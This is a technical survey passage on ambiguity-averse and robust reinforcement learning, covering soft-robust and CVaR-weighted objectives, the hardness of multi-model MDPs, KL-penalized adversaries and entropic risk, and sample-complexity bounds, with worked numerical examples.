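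In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. Derman and colleagues drew five pole lengths from a normal distribution around the nominal length of 0.3. They used the soft-robust error to train a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The aggressive agent did well near the nominal length and worse at extreme lengths, while the worst-case agent's reward was steady. The soft-robust agent beat the worst-case agent near the nominal length and the aggressive agent on longer poles. But with a second random draw of weights, it performed much like the worst-case agent.

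In the third task, Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up and balances it by applying a continuously adjustable force. The model set had ten masses around a nominal mass of 2, and the learning algorithm was an actor-critic method with neural networks. The soft-robust agent was less sensitive to changes in mass than the aggressive agent, whose reward dropped suddenly at some masses, and it performed better than the worst-case agent. But results varied widely between episodes, so Derman and colleagues scored each agent by its best 200-episode average, out of 800 test episodes per setting. This measure is a weak test of robustness because it can leave out most of an agent's failures.

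Neither task fits the theory well. The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks. A pole's length affects the transitions in every state, so the prior is not independent across states. The length also stays the same for a whole episode, but the soft-robust update treats it as if it could change at every step.

An ambiguity-neutral agent can still fall between the other two because the aggressive agent does not average over models. Suppose one policy balances the pole for 200 steps at the nominal length and 60 steps at a longer one, while another manages 180 steps at both. The aggressive agent prefers the first policy. An agent that averages over the two lengths with equal weights takes the longer pole into account, so it prefers the second policy, which averages 180 steps compared with 130 for the first. It would prefer the first if the weight on the longer pole fell below one seventh.

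In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) later tested the mean-model update with equal weights on three models, so pessimistic weights could not account for the results. Their soft-robust agent beat the non-robust agent on eight of nine simulated control tasks, but it did not beat the worst-case agent. The comparison somewhat favoured averaging, because the non-robust agent's nominal model was always the mildest of the three and the test conditions were often harsher. The non-robust agent did better when its nominal model was closer to the test conditions.

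## Combining the average with the worst tail of models

An ambiguity-neutral agent accepts any gamble with a high enough average over the models, even if it would be disastrous under one plausible model. Lobo and colleagues keep the average in their objective and add a term for the worst models. They also assume that the true model is unknown but fixed, while Derman and colleagues' soft-robust update treats it as redrawn at every step.

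The setting is batch reinforcement learning, in which the agent must choose a policy using a record of past transitions, without collecting more. The agent knows the rewards. An analyst fits a Bayesian statistical model to the record and draws perhaps 100 complete sets of transition probabilities from the posterior. These equally weighted draws form the model set.

### The objective

The tail term is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst models. A confidence level c sets how many models count: c = 0.9 means the 10% of the total weight with the lowest returns. If R_i is the policy's expected return under model i and b_i is the model's weight, the objective is

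value = (1 − w) · Σ b_i R_i + w · CVaR

The agent is ambiguity-neutral when w = 0 and considers only the tail when w = 1. If w = 1 and the tail is no larger than the weight of the worst model, the agent follows the worst-case rule.

In the earlier three-model example, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gamble returns 10, 4 or −20, and the safe action always returns 3. With c = 0.9 the tail contains only the third model, so the gamble is worth 5.2(1 − w) − 20w = 5.2 − 25.2w. This is more than the safe action's 3 only if w is below about 0.087.

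The tail can also include only part of a model's weight. With c = 0.85, it contains all of the third model's weight of 0.1 and 0.05 out of the second model's 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.1 · (−20) + 0.05 · 4)/0.15 = −12.

Lobo and colleagues propose this objective to replace the percentile criterion, which scores a policy by the highest return it reaches with a stated probability. At 85%, the gamble scores 4, because it returns at least 4 with probability 0.9. It would still score 4 if the third model's return were −2,000, while the CVaR would fall from −12 to −1,332. The percentile criterion also ignores the mean. Researchers usually approximate the criterion by planning for the worst model in a confidence region, and Lobo and colleagues argue that these regions are often so large that the policies become too cautious.

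The mixed objective changes as evidence shifts the models' weights. If data reduce the third model's weight to 0.001 and the second model gains the difference, the CVaR at c = 0.9 rises from −20 to 3.76, and the agent takes the gamble for any w. For Ellsberg's urns, an agent with w = 0.4 and c = 0.9 values a $100 bet on red at $50 if half the balls are known to be red and at about $32 if all 101 compositions are equally likely. After a sample of one red and one black ball, the second value rises to about $35, still below $50, which fits the pattern Ellsberg described.

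Both terms use expected returns, so the agent is averse to ambiguity and neutral to risk.

### An adversary with a limit on each weight

The objective is equivalent to a game against an adversary that reweights the models. For CVaR alone, the adversary may choose any weights q′ that sum to one, as long as no model gets more than b_i/(1 − c). It gives the worst model as much as this limit allows, then the next worst, until it has used up the total. In the mixed objective, the adversary controls only a share w of the weight:

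q_i = (1 − w) b_i + w q′_i

Since q′_i lies between 0 and b_i/(1 − c), the final weights satisfy

(1 − w) b_i ≤ q_i ≤ [1 − w + w/(1 − c)] b_i

Conversely, the adversary can produce any weights that respect these limits and sum to one, so the value of a policy is the lowest Σ q_i R_i over all such weights.

At w = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the adversary can reduce a model's weight by at most half or multiply it by at most 5.5. For the gamble, it puts a weight of 0.55 on the third model and leaves 0.3 and 0.15 on the others, which gives a value of 0.3 · 10 + 0.15 · 4 + 0.55 · (−20) = −7.4.

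A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how many times an adversary can multiply a model's weight. At a temperature of θ = 1, the KL adversary moved almost all the weight to the third model, while the CVaR adversary with these settings can never raise a model's weight from 0.001 to more than 0.0055. The parameters w and c also have no units, so unlike θ, they can stay the same if an analyst rescales the rewards.

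### Why the problem is hard even without the tail

Evaluating a given policy is easy. A computer calculates its return under each model, sorts the returns and combines their mean with the worst tail. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, and Lobo and colleagues note that this is true even at w = 0, where the agent only averages over fixed models.

With several fixed models, the agent can no longer choose each state's action separately, as it can in an ordinary MDP. Reaching a state is evidence about which model is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on the actions chosen in other states.

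A reduction from 3-SAT, a logic problem, shows the difficulty. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The reduction uses one model for each clause and one state for each variable, with the actions "true" and "false". Under a clause's model, the agent visits the clause's three variables in turn and earns 1 if any of its answers satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. A policy with one action per state must give the same answer for x in every clause. Its average return over equally weighted models is therefore the share of clauses it satisfies, so finding the best such policy means finding the assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

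*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses 3-SAT to prove that the averaging problem is NP-complete for problems of three or more steps. Even guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 of the best average return is NP-hard. In the construction above, an agent that answers by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average if each clause has three different variables.

The best policy also depends on what information the agent may use. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent tries one of two actions at each step until one works. Under the first model only the first action works, and it earns 1. Under the second model only the second action works, and it earns 4. Each failed attempt halves the value of a later success. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the models, the returns are:

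| Policy | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Always the second action | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Coin flip at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| First action once, then the second | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The coin flip is the best policy that depends only on the current state, which confirms Lobo and colleagues' point that such a policy may have to randomize. The last policy does better without randomizing because its action depends on the step number. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* shows more generally that, in a problem with a fixed number of steps, a computer can efficiently turn any randomized policy into a deterministic one that depends on the state and the step, without lowering the average return.

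The result does not extend to the tail term. Suppose the doctor in the earlier two-drug example treats the patient for only one month. With equal weights, w = 1, and c = 0.5, either drug is worth 0 and a coin flip between them is worth 0.5.

The NP-hardness that Grand-Clément reports for two equally weighted models holds even if policies can use the whole history. The difficulty comes from transitions that differ between models. If only the rewards differ, the agent can average them and solve one ordinary MDP, because the expected return is linear in the rewards.

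At the other end of the scale, where only the worst model counts, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two models, for policies that depend on the state and the step. For example, suppose an agent picks action A or B for each of the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2. Its total cost is the sum of the numbers for which it picked A under the first model, and the sum of those for which it picked B under the second. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 7, which the agent achieves by picking A for 5 and 2 and B for 4 and 3. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of numbers can be split evenly like this is NP-hard. An ambiguity-neutral agent that weights the two models equally can choose any policy in this example, because every policy has an average cost of 7.

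An agent that may randomize could solve this version by flipping coins, so Li adds a second decision with an extra cost that the agent avoids only by not randomizing. The problem is then NP-hard for randomized policies too. Li also constructs an example with two models in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and every small change to it raises that cost, but a very different policy achieves −1. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck, although such methods find the best policy when the agent knows the model.

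### Exact methods

Lobo and colleagues compute the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every model, state and action, one variable counts how often the agent expects to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The return under each model is a weighted sum of these counts. The program also has an on-off switch for each action in each state, and it must obey three rules:

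1. Under each model, the visits to a state equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states.
2. Exactly one action is switched on in each state.
3. If an action is switched off, its visit count is zero under every model.

The third rule forces the agent to use the same policy under all the models. Without it, the program could choose a separate policy for each model, as if the agent knew which one was true.

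To include the tail, the program uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over z of [ z − Σ b_i max(z − R_i, 0) / (1 − c) ]

The best z is the return at the edge of the tail, and the sum measures how far the worst models fall below it. For the gamble at c = 0.85, z is 4 and the formula gives 4 − 0.1 · 24/0.15 = −12, as before.

The program grows quickly. A problem with 51 states, 5 actions and 100 models needs 255 switches and 25,500 visit counts, and Lobo and colleagues do not expect the method to scale beyond small problems. They see the restriction to deterministic policies as partly an advantage, since randomizing treatments outside a medical trial may be unethical. Such a policy can also benefit from the model being fixed. For example, a tumour's size during treatment reveals something about how the patient responds to chemotherapy, and the policy can take this into account.

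Other researchers have developed methods for several fixed models under names such as multi-model, concurrent and multiple-environment MDPs. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton) gives exact methods and faster approximations with error bounds, and applies them to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, for which published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) considers objectives that depend on the policy's performance in each model. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) addresses problems without a final step using branch and bound, a search that discards groups of candidates shown not to contain the best one.

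The best history-dependent policy is at least as good as the best policy without memory. In practice, though, Su and Petrik found that existing algorithms for history-dependent policies returned worse policies than their own method, whose policies depend only on the state and the time step.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives only incomplete signals about the state. Such a set might arise when experts disagree about how to model a problem. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward over the set. Bovy and colleagues prove that any such problem can be converted into one whose models differ only in their transitions and rewards, or only in their observations and rewards, without changing the best policies. They also compute policies for standard test problems extended to several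 models.

### A rectangular approximation

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues use two steps to replace their objective with a robust MDP that a computer can solve state by state.

The first step averages the models before calculating the return. In the exact objective, the adversary picks weights q, and the policy's value is the weighted average of its returns, Σ q_i R(π, P_i). The approximation instead uses R(π, Σ q_i P_i), the return in a single model with averaged transition probabilities. This treats the model as if it were redrawn at every step, and the result can be too high or too low. In the earlier two-state chain, the same replacement raised the average reward from 0.405 to 0.5.

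The second step lets the adversary choose different weights in each state, which makes the model set rectangular. This can lower the value of a policy but never raise it, because the adversary keeps its earlier options and gains new ones.

Each update is then simple, especially if the adversary can also choose separately for each action. In that case, the computer calculates each action's expected r + γv(s′) under every model, sorts the results, and adds (1 − w) times their mean to w times their CVaR. It then picks the action with the highest total. If the adversary must use the same weights for all actions in a state, the agent may need to randomize, and the computer solves a small linear program instead.

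For large or continuous problems, Lobo and colleagues propose soft-robust value iteration, which simulates episodes in the mean model and applies the update to the states that the agent visits. It then fits a weighted sum of state features to the results and repeats until the values settle. At w = 0 the adversary has no freedom, so the method plans in the mean model. The method therefore loses much of the benefit of assuming a fixed model, which was one of the main reasons for the exact objective.

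For exact solutions of the approximate problem, Lobo and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ (2γ · r_max · ε₁ + ε₂) / (1 − γ)

The loss is the difference in the original objective between the best policy and the approximation's policy, and r_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The term ε₁ measures how much the expected discounted visits to states can differ between two models under the same policy. The term ε₂ measures the effect of letting the adversary choose separately in each state. It is zero if the models rank in the same order from best to worst in every state, because the adversary would then choose the same weights in each one.

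The bound is loose. At γ = 0.9, every return lies between −10 r_max and 10 r_max, so no loss can exceed 20 r_max. Even with ε₂ = 0, the bound is 18 · r_max · ε₁, which is below 20 r_max only if ε₁ is less than about 1.1, and ε₁ can be as large as 20. The bound is therefore informative only if all the models lead the agent to nearly the same states, which is often not the case when they disagree about important transitions.

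A rectangular set can also be much larger than the set it replaces. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, consider a ball of models around a single estimate. As the number of states grows, the ball fills an exponentially shrinking fraction of the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Most of the extra volume consists of models with large errors in many states at once, which are unlikely. But volume is only a rough guide to pessimism, because the worst-case return depends on a single model. Kumar and colleagues developed a way to evaluate a policy's worst case over such balls without first making the set rectangular. They argue that the standard proof of NP-hardness does not apply to balls, because it relies on sets bounded by many flat faces. Lobo and colleagues' adversary chooses from a set with flat faces,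 so their argument about balls does not carry over to that problem.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten policies are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is 1 unless all ten are too low, so on average the agent expects a return of almost 1 but gets 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In reinforcement learning, the effect draws the agent towards poorly understood states, where the largest overestimates are likely to be.

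Lobo and colleagues define the post-decision surprise as the chosen policy's return in the true model minus its estimated value. A negative average surprise means the agent suffers from the curse. They prove that the exact objective's average surprise is zero at w = 0 and never negative for larger w.

At w = 0, a policy's estimated value is its average return over the posterior. If the true model is a random draw from that posterior, this average is also the expected return in the true model, regardless of how the agent chose the policy. For larger w, the estimate is no higher than the average because the CVaR never exceeds the mean, so the true return is on average at least as high as the estimate.

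This argument applies to any policy, not just the best one. An agent can therefore avoid the curse by evaluating a policy with its posterior average, which is much easier than solving the NP-hard problem. But the argument holds only if the prior is correct and the average covers the whole posterior. Optimizing over 100 draws favours policies that happen to suit those draws, so the curse can return. The tail is more vulnerable to this than the mean, because at c = 0.9 it depends on only ten of the 100 draws.

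Lobo and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a problem with five states and three actions. They drew the true model from the prior and gave the agent 100 transitions collected by a random policy. Planning with the observed frequencies led to a large average disappointment. Planning in the mean model reduced it slightly, and planning with the exact objective eliminated it.

### Pest control and cancer treatment

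The first of Lobo and colleagues' two main studies is a simulated pest-control problem. The state is one of 51 pest population levels, and the five actions are increasingly strong pesticide treatments. The reward is the crop profit minus the pesticide cost. Lobo and colleagues estimated a population model from 300 transitions in a single episode and drew 100 posterior samples. They set w = 0.5 and c = 0.7, so the tail contained the worst 30 samples.

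They compared their exact method with two others. The policy optimized for the mean model had the highest average return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The policy optimized for the worst model in a confidence region was safer, but it had a lower average return and still had some very poor outcomes. When they varied w, both the exact method and the approximation achieved better combinations of mean and tail returns than earlier methods designed for the percentile criterion.

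Lobo and colleagues scored the policies on the same 100 samples used to compute them. On those samples, no deterministic policy that depends only on the state can beat the exact method's score on its own objective. The comparison shows how large the advantage was, but not whether it would carry over to other models. The samples also came from an exponential model of population growth, while the simulator used logistic growth, which slows as the population nears a limit. It is therefore possible that no sampled model was close to the simulator's true dynamics, and the scores do not measure returns in the simulator.

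The second study used separate models for testing. In a simulation of tumour growth, the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, based on four measurements. Lobo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 600 transitions from 20 simulated patients. According to the main text, they trained the agents on 100 posterior samples and tested them on 50 others, but the appendix swaps these numbers. They measured the tail at c = 0.9, so with 50 test models it contained only five.

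They compared soft-robust value iteration at w = 0.25, 0.75 and 1 with two neural-network agents. One agent was trained with Derman and colleagues' mean-model update and the other with a worst-case update. For suitable values of w, soft-robust value iteration had better mean and tail returns than both agents. The objective may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also used different learning algorithms and represented values differently.

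A higher w improved the tail and a lower w improved the mean on the training models, as intended, but this pattern did not fully hold on the test models. Lobo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to generalization error and leave it for future work. A wrong prior cannot explain the discrepancy, because the test models came from the same posterior as the training models. A value of w that produces a cautious policy on one sample of models may not do so on the next, even if the analyst's beliefs are correct.

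A smaller experiment in the appendix gives a similar result. An agent swims against a current through 20 positions, and the model set is based on only 15 observed transitions. The tail return was highest at w = 0.75, even though w = 1 puts all the weight on the tail.

### Averaging with a limit on the policy

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, question whether batch learning needs a penalty for uncertainty. They argue that such penalties keep agents too close to the recorded data and prevent them from generalizing. Their method draws a new model from a set of learned models at each simulated step and maximizes the average return. If the probability of drawing each model is fixed, this is the same as planning in the mean model. To stop the agent from exploiting errors in the models, the method penalizes policies that move far from a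 reference policy and limits how much the policy can change in each update.

The method outperformed leading alternatives on standard benchmarks. It gives a model more weight when the model's predictions agree with the agent's current value estimates, so the weights are not ordinary posterior beliefs. The objective is also ambiguity-neutral for any given weights. Staying close to a reference policy protects the agent from a disastrous model only to the extent that the reference policy already avoids the disaster.

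## Penalizing changes to the transition probabilities

Sometimes an analyst has only one model, such as a simulator, and suspects that it is slightly wrong but cannot list the alternatives. The penalized adversary of Zhang and colleagues suits this case. At every step, it may replace the nominal next-state probabilities P(· | s, a) with any others, P̂(· | s, a), with a penalty of θ per unit of KL divergence. This θ is a θ-within because it applies inside a single model.

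### The Bellman equation

The agent picks the policy that maximizes the lowest value the adversary can achieve for

expected sum over t of γ^t · [ r(s_t, a_t) + γθ KL(P̂_t ‖ P) ]

The penalty has a plus sign because the adversary minimizes the total. It has an extra factor of γ because it applies to the transition into the next state, whose value the agent also discounts by γ.

The adversary chooses separately for every state, action and step, so the problem splits into steps. If the next state s′ is worth v(s′), the adversary minimizes Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + θ KL(P̂ ‖ P). This is the minimization behind multiplier preferences, with next states in place of models, so its result is an entropic value. The Bellman equation is therefore

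v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − γθ ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−v(s′)/θ) ]

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the expected value of the next state with its entropic value. If no next-state value changes by more than ε, neither does the entropic value, so each pass still shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Planning takes about as much computation as in an ordinary MDP.

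Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 9. At θ = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.9 · e^(−5) + 0.1 ≈ 0.106, and the entropic value is −2 ln 0.106 ≈ 4.49. The adversary raises the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.1/0.106 ≈ 0.94, which lowers the expected value to 0.57 and adds a penalty of 3.92, for a total of 4.49. An action that leads for certain to a state worth 5 keeps its value of 5, because the adversary cannot use transitions that have probability zero under the nominal model. The agent therefore prefers that action if the immediate rewards are equal.

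### Equivalence with risk sensitivity

The Bellman equation contains no explicit adversary. It also describes a risk-averse agent that trusts the nominal model completely. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence for a whole class of penalties.

Their theorem uses convex risk measures, which assign higher numbers to worse uncertain prospects. Better outcomes never raise the risk, adding a guaranteed gain of m lowers it by m, and the risk of a weighted average of two prospects is at most the same weighted average of their risks. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied had shown that every convex risk measure can be written as a game against a penalized adversary. Zhang and colleagues apply the measure to the next state's value at every step and show that the risk-sensitive agent and the agent facing a penalized adversary then assign the same value to every stationary policy and have the same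 best policy. A KL penalty corresponds to the entropic risk measure.

The proof works backwards from the last step of a finite problem and then lets the number of steps grow. It shows that at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state, even though the agent could randomize or use its whole history. The adversary also has a best response that stays the same over time, so it gains nothing from being able to change the probabilities at each step.

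The equivalence depends on whether the agent's own randomness counts as risk. Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between two actions, one that always leads to a state worth 10 and one that always leads to a state worth 0. Zhang and colleagues take the ordinary average over the agent's actions, so the flip is worth 5. An older definition, the Markov risk measure, also counts the flip as risk, which makes it worth 1.37 at θ = 2. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

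The agent also differs from one that applies the entropic formula once, to the total discounted return. For this second agent, a difference of 10 that arises t steps from now changes the total by only 10γ^t, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to θ/γ^t. At γ = 0.9, the effective temperature for events 20 steps away is about eight times as high, so this agent is nearly neutral about risks in the far future. The step-by-step rule applies the same θ at every step. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that the whole-return version has no obvious Bellman equation and can lead to plans that are no longer optimal for the agent at later steps. They add that the step-by-step version discourages the agent from entering risky states at all, which may be too conservative for some applications.

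### Policy gradient

A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that improves its value fastest. In the tabular case, it directly adjusts the probability of each action in each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every policy visits every state under the adversary's response, a policy that no small change can improve is the best overall. Gradient steps therefore cannot get stuck at a worse policy, as they can when the agent prepares for the worst of several fixed models. Other researchers have shown that for Markov risk measures, a policy that no small change can improve may not be the best overall.

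The number of updates needed to come within ε of the best value is at most

16 |A| M⁴ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |A| is the number of actions and 1/M is a lower bound on the discounted share of time the agent spends in any state. The same proof technique gives M² for ordinary MDPs, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the higher power is necessary. With 14 equally likely starting states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10^16 updates. In their simulations with 14 states and three actions, where they used a larger step size than the theorem allows, the method found the exact best policy in 67 to 234 updates.

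In these simulations, the states form a ring. The agent moves left, moves right or stays, and with probability α it misses its target by one state on either side. One part of the ring has the highest reward, 5, but is dangerous to miss. The other parts have lower rewards and are less dangerous to miss. At α = 0.01 and θ = 10, the agent went to the highest reward. At θ = 1 it settled in the medium-risk part, and raising α to 0.15 made it move to the low-risk part.

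Zhang and colleagues also computed each policy's worst-case return over KL balls (sets of all models within a given KL divergence of the nominal one). For large balls, the penalized policies had higher worst-case returns than the policy optimal for the nominal model. They were about as robust as policies optimized for a ball, and sometimes more robust when the test ball was much larger than the one assumed in training. The more cautious policies tended to do worse when the test ball was small.

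These gradients were exact, which requires knowing the nominal model. Estimating them from data is hard because the formula averages over the states the agent would visit under the adversary's transition probabilities, while the data come from the nominal model.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Zhang and colleagues propose a different method, robust fitted-Z iteration, for agents that must learn from recorded transitions. It avoids a problem with the logarithm in the Bellman equation. If the agent estimates the entropic value in the example above from a single observed next state, the formula returns the value of that state, 10 or 0. These estimates average 9, which is the expected value without an adversary, instead of 4.49.

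The remedy is to learn the average inside the logarithm and take the logarithm afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and define

Z(s, a) = expected value of exp(−max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) / θ)

so that Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γθ ln Z(s, a). Because Z is an ordinary expectation, a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. The algorithm has three steps:

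1. It starts with Z = 1 everywhere.
2. For each recorded transition, it computes the exponential from the current Z at the observed next state, and fits a new function Z to these targets by least squares. It repeats this step many times.
3. It outputs the policy that picks the action with the highest r(s, a) − γθ ln Z(s, a).

The targets involve the reward of every action available in the next state, so the agent has to know the reward function.

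The guarantee requires three assumptions. The fitted functions must stay between e^(−1/(θ(1−γ))) and 1, the range of Z when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The function class must be able to represent the result of each update to within an error ε_c. Finally, the data must include each state-action pair at least 1/C times as often as the agent could reach it under any policy and any model whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most 1/θ at each step. The adversary may choose models outside this set. In the example at θ = 2, its divergence is 1.96, which exceeds the limit of 0.5.

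With N transitions, K iterations and a finite class F of candidate functions, the policy's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2γ^K/(1 − γ)² + θ e^(1/(θ(1−γ))) · 2γC/(1 − γ)² · [ 4√(2 ln|F|/N) + 5√(2 ln(8/δ)/N) + ε_c ]

The first term comes from stopping after K iterations. The rest comes from limited data and imperfect fitting, and its size depends heavily on θ. At γ = 0.9, the factor θ e^(1/(θ(1−γ))) is smallest at θ = 10, where it is about 27. It is about 297 at θ = 2 and 22,000 at θ = 1. The number of samples the bound requires grows with the square of this factor, so it is over 600,000 times as large at θ = 1 as at θ = 10. The factor also grows when θ is very large, even though the problem then approaches ordinary reinforcement learning, so the bound must be too pessimistic for very large θ.

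Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a 100-state version of the ring, with a small neural network for Z. The policy's shortfall fell close to zero, and its worst-case return over KL balls held up better than that of the nominal model's optimal policy. But training became unstable at low temperatures, and the results depended on careful tuning of the learning rate and batch sizes.

### The exponential cost of caution

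Zhang and colleagues could not say whether the exponential factor was a weakness of their proof. Mortensen and Talebi largely settled the question for problems with S states and A actions, assuming a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. With the same Bellman equation and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least on the order of

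(S · A · θ² / ε²) · e^(1/(θ(1−γ)))

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner with a fixed dataset has fewer options than one that can choose its samples, so it cannot avoid an exponential factor either.

Rare disasters can make the entropic value hard to estimate. Suppose θ = 1 and an action leads to a state worth 10, except for a 1-in-22,000 chance of a state worth 0. The rare outcome lowers the expected value by less than 0.0005 but lowers the entropic value from 10 to 9.31, because the adversary would raise its probability to one half. The agent would need about 22,000 observations of that action to expect to see the outcome once.

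Mortensen and Talebi also analysed a simple algorithm that samples every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the Bellman equation with them. Their upper bound had twice the exponent of the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) removed the factor of two from the exponent with a better analysis of the same algorithm. At γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, this cuts the bound by a factor of 22,000. For estimating values, the upper and lower bounds now differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. For finding a good policy, the gap is larger by a factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller.

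*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound without an exponential factor for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses squared differences between probabilities. An analyst who chooses KL for its simple formula may therefore need much more data than one who uses chi-squared if θ is well below 1/(1 − γ).

### A penalty or a hard limit

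The common alternative to a KL penalty is a KL ball of radius ρ, which limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. The two behave differently when the stakes change. The table compares the earlier example with a version whose stakes are one tenth as large. With ρ = 1.96, both adversaries choose the same probabilities in the original example.

| | Next state worth 10 or 0 | Next state worth 1 or 0 |
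|---|---|---|
| Expected value in the nominal model | 9 | 0.9 |
| KL penalty, θ = 2: probability of the bad state | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| KL penalty, θ = 2: value | 4.49 | 0.87 |
| KL ball, ρ = 1.96: probability of the bad state | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| KL ball, ρ = 1.96: value | 0.57 | 0.06 |

When changes are penalized, the adversary makes large ones only where they do enough harm to outweigh the penalty, so the agent is nearly neutral about small gambles and very cautious about large ones. If the adversary is instead restricted to a ball, the suspected error in the model doesn't depend on the stakes.

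A ball is easier to justify from data, because an analyst can choose its radius so that it contains the true model with, say, 95% probability. There is no comparable statistical method for choosing θ. But a penalty gives some protection however far the true model is from the nominal one. If the true probabilities differ from the nominal ones by at most ρ at each step, the definition of the objective implies that a policy's true expected return is at least its penalized value minus γθρ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, θ = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.18. The guarantee weakens gradually as ρ grows, as in Ben-Tal and coauthors' original soft robust model.

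Yang and colleagues prove that for any ball there is a penalty that gives the same optimal value from a given starting distribution, and vice versa. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) replaces a ball with the KL-penalized update on similar grounds. However, one radius cannot generally reproduce the penalized values in every state. In the table's examples, the ball would need a radius of 0.63 to give a value of 4.49 but only 0.0034 to give 0.87.

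The penalty is easier to compute with. The worst expected value over a KL ball is

max over ν ≥ 0 of [ −ν ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−v(s′)/ν) − νρ ]

This is an entropic value for which the computer has to find a new temperature ν for every state and action, while a penalty fixes the temperature in advance. Yang and colleagues explain that when a learning algorithm searches for ν by following noisy gradients, the search isn't guaranteed to converge for a ball because the gradients can be arbitrarily large. The gradients are bounded for the penalized problem, which allowed Yang and colleagues to design a learning algorithm that stores a few numbers for each state and action instead of a full table of transition probabilities.

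Both versions give biased estimates if the agent plugs a single observed next state into the formula. The Z function removes this bias for a KL penalty, but a ball has no equally simple fix because the right temperature is unknown. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that existing methods usually draw many samples per update to control the bias. For small balls, it replaces the worst expected value with the mean of the next state's value minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation. For the state worth 10 or 0 and ρ = 0.005, this gives 9 − 0.1 · 3 = 8.7. The algorithm keeps running averages of the value and its square, so it needs only one sample of each action per update. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n updates. The theory requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) to be less than 1, which at γ = 0.9 means a radius below about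 0.006, although the method worked for larger radii in their experiment.

For a penalty with a large θ, the approximation given earlier subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. Multiplying the stakes by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten but the variance by a hundred, so only the penalized agent becomes disproportionately cautious as stakes rise.

### Learning while acting

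An agent that has neither a simulator nor a dataset must explore. It trains in the nominal environment but must learn a policy that does well against the adversary, which may lead it to states it rarely visits during training.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this difficulty by a ratio C: the largest factor by which the adversary can raise the probability of visiting any state at any step. Their algorithm solves the robust Bellman equation with estimated probabilities and adds a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried. It is therefore optimistic about what it has not tried and pessimistic about the model. For a KL penalty and K episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the best penalized value grows at most in proportion to

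(1 + θ e^(H/θ) √S) · H · √(C · S · A · K)

once K is large, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode thus falls as 1/√K. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on C and K in general. For hard balls, He and colleagues construct problems in which C, and with it the shortfall, is exponential in the number of actions.

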